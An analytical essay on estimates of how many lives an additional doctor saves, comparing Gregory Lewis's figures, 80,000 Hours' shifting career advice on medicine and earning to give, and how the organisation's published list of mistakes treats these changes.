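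The cost of saving a life through donations would have to rise greatly, to about $126,000, before donating a tenth of a British doctor's salary saved no more lives than an additional doctor does on Lewis's regression. Even if that doctor adds 6.8 life-years a year, as in the comparison of English general practices, the cost would have to reach about $46,000.

How years are converted into lives matters less, but it could change the ratio by a factor of two in either direction. Malaria mostly kills children under five. A three-year-old in a poor African country who lives to 64, the average life expectancy there, gains 61 years rather than 30. But MacAskill notes that some published conversion factors would raise the cost of a QALY from $120 to $240.

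None of this counts against being a doctor as such, since doctors can also donate. It suggests that a doctor who gives away a tenth of their salary does most of their good that way, and people in other well-paid jobs could give as much. Donations favour one career over another only if the person would give more in it. Lewis first planned to choose a lucrative specialty and donate more, a strategy known as earning to give, which 80,000 Hours later retreated from. But he points out that if most of a doctor's impact comes from earnings, it may be worth looking at jobs outside medicine that pay even better.

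### Working where doctors are scarce

A doctor could also move to a country with fewer doctors. The third instalment of the rewrite for 80,000 Hours gives rough estimates for five countries. Lewis converts each into the donation that would do as much good over a 40-year career, at $5,000 per life:

| Country | Doctors per 100,000 people | DALYs averted per additional doctor per year | Equivalent donation |
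|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 300 | 2.5 | $17,000 |
| United States | 260 | 3 | $20,000 |
| India | 70 | 14 | $93,000 |
| Kenya | 20 | 62 | $413,000 |
| Burundi | 10 | 141 | $940,000 |

The figure for Burundi amounts to 188 lives over a career, 56 times the British figure. None of the table's figures has been divided to account for replacement or shared credit.

Lewis says he put each country's number of doctors into the model from the previous instalment, but the simple curve printed there does not produce these results. Even with its missing zero restored and its results halved to allow for wealth and other factors, it gives about 40 DALYs for India, 290 for Kenya and 660 for Burundi. All five published figures fit a less steep curve, in which the effect of an extra doctor is multiplied by about 2.3 each time the number of doctors halves. The figures probably come from the regression,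 for which Lewis transformed the variables where necessary. The two curves give similar results for rich countries but differ nearly fivefold for the poorest, so the estimate for Burundi depends heavily on which curve is used.

Lewis considers the estimates even more uncertain than the British one and expects the true benefit of moving to be smaller than the table suggests. Médecins Sans Frontières, which sends medical staff to poor countries and conflict zones, often requires long postgraduate experience and does not always recruit in every specialty, but it always wants donations. It may therefore lack money more than willing doctors, and a volunteer may be fairly easy to replace. Countries with poor health may also need better nutrition and sanitation more than they need doctors.

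His remaining doubt, which he calls speculation, is that another community health worker might be more useful than another doctor, because many unmet needs in poor countries do not require a medical degree. The Nigerian experiment in *When a Doctor Falls from the Sky* is evidence against this, at least for newborns, because early infant mortality fell measurably only where the extra person was a doctor. However, the experiment did not compare costs, and a health service might be able to employ several less trained workers for the price of one doctor.

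Even if the figure for Burundi is right, a doctor who stays in the United States can match it by donating $940,000 over 40 years. That is about $23,500 a year, or 12% of the $200,000 that Lewis gives as the average salary of an American doctor.

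## How the advice changed, and what 80,000 Hours lists as its mistakes

In his 2012 posts, Lewis called the lives a doctor saves "a vast amount of good" and the chance to do 30 times more by donating "awesome". He thought the result should cheer up everyone else too, because most people in rich countries could do good on that scale without becoming a doctor or an aid worker. He did not try to talk anyone out of medicine, and a reader who wanted to study it could still do so and give away a tenth of their salary.

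The 2015 review for 80,000 Hours was much less encouraging. It concluded "we lean against recommending medicine", and the small number of lives saved was only one of the reasons. Training takes at least two or three years longer than an ordinary degree in the UK and at least five years longer in the US, where new doctors have an average debt of $170,000. Doctors can move into finance or consulting, but someone who wants those jobs would do better to start there. The public trusts doctors, but few doctors become legislators. Medical schools are also so selective that people who can get in usually have other good options. Lewis estimated that 32% of British applicants won a place in 2014.

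The review still recommended medicine to people who were much better suited to it than to anything else, and called it a strong first step for anyone set on a career in health. People who were already doctors had less reason to leave, because they had already done the training.

When 80,000 Hours announced the review, it asked whether people who want to save lives should study medicine and answered "Probably not", citing "the best research". But Lewis writes in the review that health economists had not studied the question directly, and his figures come from his own draft paper. The economist Robin Hanson, who quotes the announcement in Overcoming Bias' *Docs Not So Helpful*, had made the general argument before Lewis produced his figures, writing in 2006 that doctors cannot take full credit for the value of their services.

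### From donations to direct work

The falling estimate explains little of this change. In 2012 Lewis estimated that a medical career produced 600 QALYs, which at £16 per QALY was equivalent to a gift of about £10,000. By the time of *Saving the world and healing the sick*, he had cut the estimate to 150 QALYs but raised the price of a QALY to £60, so the equivalent gift was still £9,000. The comparison should therefore have been about as convincing in 2012 as in 2015.

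The bigger change was in what 80,000 Hours recommended instead of clinical work. In 2012 the alternative was donating money. Its 2015 review ranked biomedical research first among the options within medicine, followed by public health and health policy, and then management. The review suggested earning to give mainly for older doctors in the wrong field. In the 2023 rewrite, Lewis sums up his view as "medicine: not a no-brainer". He prefers medical research, public health, running health charities or reducing biological risk, and adds that the best option may be outside medicine, such as work on advanced AI.

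Lewis's main argument for research is that a discovery can help every patient with a disease, while a clinician treats one patient at a time. Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin developed the first polio vaccines. Somebody else would eventually have developed them, so Salk and Sabin deserve credit only for the time they saved. But polio used to paralyse hundreds of thousands of people a year, so bringing the vaccine forward by one week would have spared thousands of children. That is a much larger benefit than a doctor's clinical work provides, whether that work saves two lives or 20.

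However, this compares a typical doctor with two of the most successful medical researchers in history. Someone choosing a career needs to know what an additional researcher achieves on average, including those whose ideas fail, and Lewis says this is hard to calculate. The case for research over clinical work may well be right, but the numbers supporting it are weaker than those supporting the case for donations.

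### Lewis's career and *Doing Good Better*

Lewis had heard the argument about replacement during his training. He recalls in his interview with Stafforini that a paediatrician told him that if he were not there to give a life-saving treatment, the doctor down the hall would do the same. In his first year of work, from August 2013, Lewis earned £33,214 and gave away £10,836. He later increased his giving to about half his pay. His plan to earn to give was realistic, since average earnings differ about threefold between specialties, mostly because some offer much more private work.

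He did not follow that plan. By the time of the interview he was training in public health, and he later moved into biosecurity, where he works to prevent biological catastrophes such as an extreme pandemic. 80,000 Hours says in its career guide that the findings about doctors motivated him to leave clinical medicine. They don't explain why he chose biosecurity, since the comparison with donations favoured a better-paid job.

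Stafforini's interview was research for *Doing Good Better*, the 2015 book by William MacAskill, another co-founder of 80,000 Hours. The book discusses Lewis's story in its fourth and fifth chapters. In the interview, Lewis estimated the benefit of a doctor's career at about 200 DALYs, or six lives, before any reduction to account for the work of other staff or for the doctor who would otherwise have taken the job.

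The tenth-anniversary edition still uses his case to show what a doctor could achieve by earning to give. It says that in a particularly lucrative specialty, his donations would save "dozens" of lives. MacAskill has since corrected this to "over a dozen" in his online notes:

$70,000 ÷ $5,117 per life ≈ 13.7 lives

The $70,000 is half of the $140,000 he gives as the average base salary of a UK oncologist, so it appears to represent one year of donations. The correction concerns only those donations, and the notes contain no correction to the number of lives Lewis would save by treating patients. They do acknowledge that the first edition should have cited Brian Tomasik, who was one of the first to write about replaceability in career choice and coined the term "earn to give".

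### Is medical training worth it for other work?

Even if the best jobs for doctors are outside the clinic, a medical degree could still be useful career capital. High Impact Medicine, a group that helps medical students and doctors do more good, is more favourable to this idea than Lewis is. *High Impact Medicine 6 months later* describes its main programme, an eight-week reading group on high-impact work that medics can do alongside clinical practice while learning from it. Participants ranged from first-year students to senior doctors.

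In the 2015 review for 80,000 Hours, Lewis supported this view, writing that a clinical background is an advantage in public health and policy jobs. It also makes a research career less risky, because a doctor whose research fails can return to practice, whereas other scientists may get stuck in a series of temporary jobs. *Is medical school high impact*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the more cautious case that the answer depends on the country, the university, and how much of the course is useful elsewhere. One commenter replied that this was still too generous and that, given the chance again, they would have tried harder to get funding to drop out and study something else, which would have saved about six years.

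In the rewrite for 80,000 Hours, Lewis objects that medical training is often useful for high-impact work but seldom necessary. His own training is "occasionally handy" in biosecurity and was somewhat handier in public health, but many people without medical training do well in both fields. Salk and Sabin were physicians, but Maurice Hilleman, who developed 40 vaccines, was not. Lewis also points out that a researcher who spends two days a week in a clinic gives up 40% of their research time. To compensate, the clinical work would have to make the other three days two thirds more productive.

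The training itself is easier to justify. Becoming a doctor can add about five years to the time it takes to become a researcher. In a 40-year career, the remaining 35 years would have to be about 14% more valuable to compensate. That seems plausible for someone who runs clinical trials, but much less so for someone who works on biosecurity policy. Lewis gives examples of successful people with and without medical degrees, but these cannot show how much the training helped.

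Qualified doctors have already completed their training, and Lewis agrees that they can make good use of their career capital if they change direction. His objection applies mainly to applicants and new students, who could still avoid most of the training. Among the participants in High Impact Medicine's programme, first-year students therefore most need to hear it.

Probably Good, another careers advice organisation, combines the two approaches in its guide to medicine. It suggests looking for the clinical work where doctors are most needed, but also considering biosecurity, medical research, public health or starting a non-profit. It thinks these could do several times as much good as ordinary clinical work.

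### The figures still in circulation

The 2015 review is still online in 2026, with its rating of "sometimes recommended" and its figure of four healthy years for each year of work. Todd (2023), in *In which career can you make the biggest contribution?*, says a doctor adds "several hundred years" of healthy life. In his rewrite from the same year, Lewis estimates one or two lives saved, while the figure in the current career guide is about three.

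The 80,000 Hours career guide uses the doctor as its opening example of how much difference a person can make. It lists four reasons why the estimate for a doctor is so low, including the work of other staff and replacement by another applicant. It presents Lewis's estimate of 100 healthy years per career as the result of putting "all of these factors together". But in the rewrite, 100 is the figure before Lewis allows for either of those two factors. An earlier edition of the guide also gave 100 years but listed only three reasons, so adding replacement did not change the total.

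The guide also says that "an average doctor" achieves these 100 years, but that is Lewis's estimate for an additional doctor. His estimate for the average doctor is 2,100 years, about 20 times as much.

According to the guide, the graph of doctors and disease suggests that British doctors would have 2 to 10 times as much impact if they worked in the countryside of Nigeria or India, which has under 40 doctors for every 100,000 inhabitants. Lewis's 2023 curve gives about 40 times at that density of doctors, and the 2015 review gave 40 to 50 times for a poorer country. The guide's range may be lower because it allows for wealth and other factors, but the guide does not explain the difference.

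None of this much affects the guide's main argument that some careers do vastly more good than others. 80,000 Hours compares the doctor with David Nalin, who helped develop oral rehydration therapy, a drink of water, sugar and salt that prevents deaths from diarrhoea. If Nalin brought the treatment forward by five months, which 80,000 Hours admits is a guess, he saved about 500,000 lives. Even if that figure is ten times too high and the estimate of three lives for a doctor is ten times too low, Nalin saved more than 1,600 times as many lives as the doctor. The comparison is uneven, though, because 80,000 Hours says a doctor must share the credit with colleagues but gives Nalin all the credit for the five months.

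### What the list of mistakes covers

80,000 Hours last updated *Our mistakes*, its public list of errors, in early 2023. That was a few months before Lewis's rewrite, so the list could not have covered the latest estimate. It also has no entry on the fall from 20 lives to 5, which was more than seven years old by then. Its entries for 2012 to 2014 concern strategy, staffing and operations. In the introduction to another version, 80,000 Hours describes the list as a selection that is "not exhaustive", so a missing entry does not show that it stands by the 2012 figures.

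The closest entries are from the review of June 2014 to April 2015. In one, 80,000 Hours says it presented "an overly simple view of replaceability" and may have led some people to turn down jobs at high-impact organisations. It still thinks many of its earlier uses of the replaceability argument were correct. Medicine is probably one of the better places to apply it, because the number of training places is fixed, so 80,000 Hours is not withdrawing the 2012 reasoning about doctors in this entry.

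In another entry, 80,000 Hours says it let people associate it too closely with earning to give. It realised this in August 2014, when many people at an effective altruism conference saw it mainly as an advocate of that strategy, though it had always thought only a minority should pursue it. The posts about doctors probably contributed to the impression, because their most striking result was the comparison with donations. In a much later entry, 80,000 Hours regrets presenting Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, as a good example of earning to give. FTX collapsed in November 2022, too late to explain a change of advice that was already visible in 2015.

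80,000 Hours also says that it put too little emphasis on personal fit (how likely someone is to excel in a job), though its 2015 review of medicine does make an exception for people who are much better suited to medicine than to other careers. In a 2017 entry, it admits that its career guide put too much weight on flexible career capital, which led some readers to take jobs such as consulting when entering a priority field directly would have been better. The same reasoning counts against medical school as a route to other work.

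The 2018 entry is the most relevant to the conflicting figures. 80,000 Hours had hundreds of pages of old content but the equivalent of only two full-time staff working on content, one of them mostly on the podcast. Old advice easily stopped matching its views, so the organisation planned to add automatic warnings to old articles. The entry does not mention medicine, and its main example is an article on career capital.

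A change in a published number can be a revised estimate, where better analysis replaces a reasonable earlier attempt. A misleading presentation gives readers the wrong idea of what a figure means or how certain it is, and an admitted mistake is one that the organisation itself describes as such. On those definitions:

| Change or statement | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 20 lives, then 5, then one or two | Revised estimate | Lewis called the first figures very rough and later allowed for more factors |
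| The 2012 range of 600 to 920 QALYs | Misleading presentation | It was far narrower than the data allowed |
| 100 years for "an average doctor" after "all of these factors" | Misleading presentation | It describes an additional doctor and leaves out two of the factors |
| Replaceability, earning to give and personal fit | Admitted mistakes | The list has an entry for each |
| Old articles that no longer match current views | Admitted mistake | The list covers the general problem, without mentioning medicine |

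Todd's reversal of the shares of doctors added and displaced is a plain error, and the list has no entry on it.

80,000 Hours treated a similar problem with its own impact differently. In 2019 Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, contacted some of the people whose career changes 80,000 Hours had counted among its greatest successes. When Cotra asked in more detail what they would have done otherwise, some said that 80,000 Hours had played a much smaller part than it claimed. Cotra estimated that the 2018 evaluation had overstated 80,000 Hours' effect on these careers by a factor of two. 80,000 Hours called this the most important mistake it found that year. It had taken credit for changes that other parts of the effective altruism community would have caused anyway, much as a doctor might take credit for patients whom a colleague would have treated.

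The estimate for doctors fell by far more than a factor of two, but a large correction does not by itself make the original estimate a mistake. 80,000 Hours could have discovered the factor-of-two error in 2018 by questioning people more closely. It could not have checked the doctor estimate that way, because patients cannot say what would have happened with one fewer doctor. The 2012 range of 600 to 920 QALYs, however, was an avoidable mistake, because Lewis's own regression already showed that it was too narrow.
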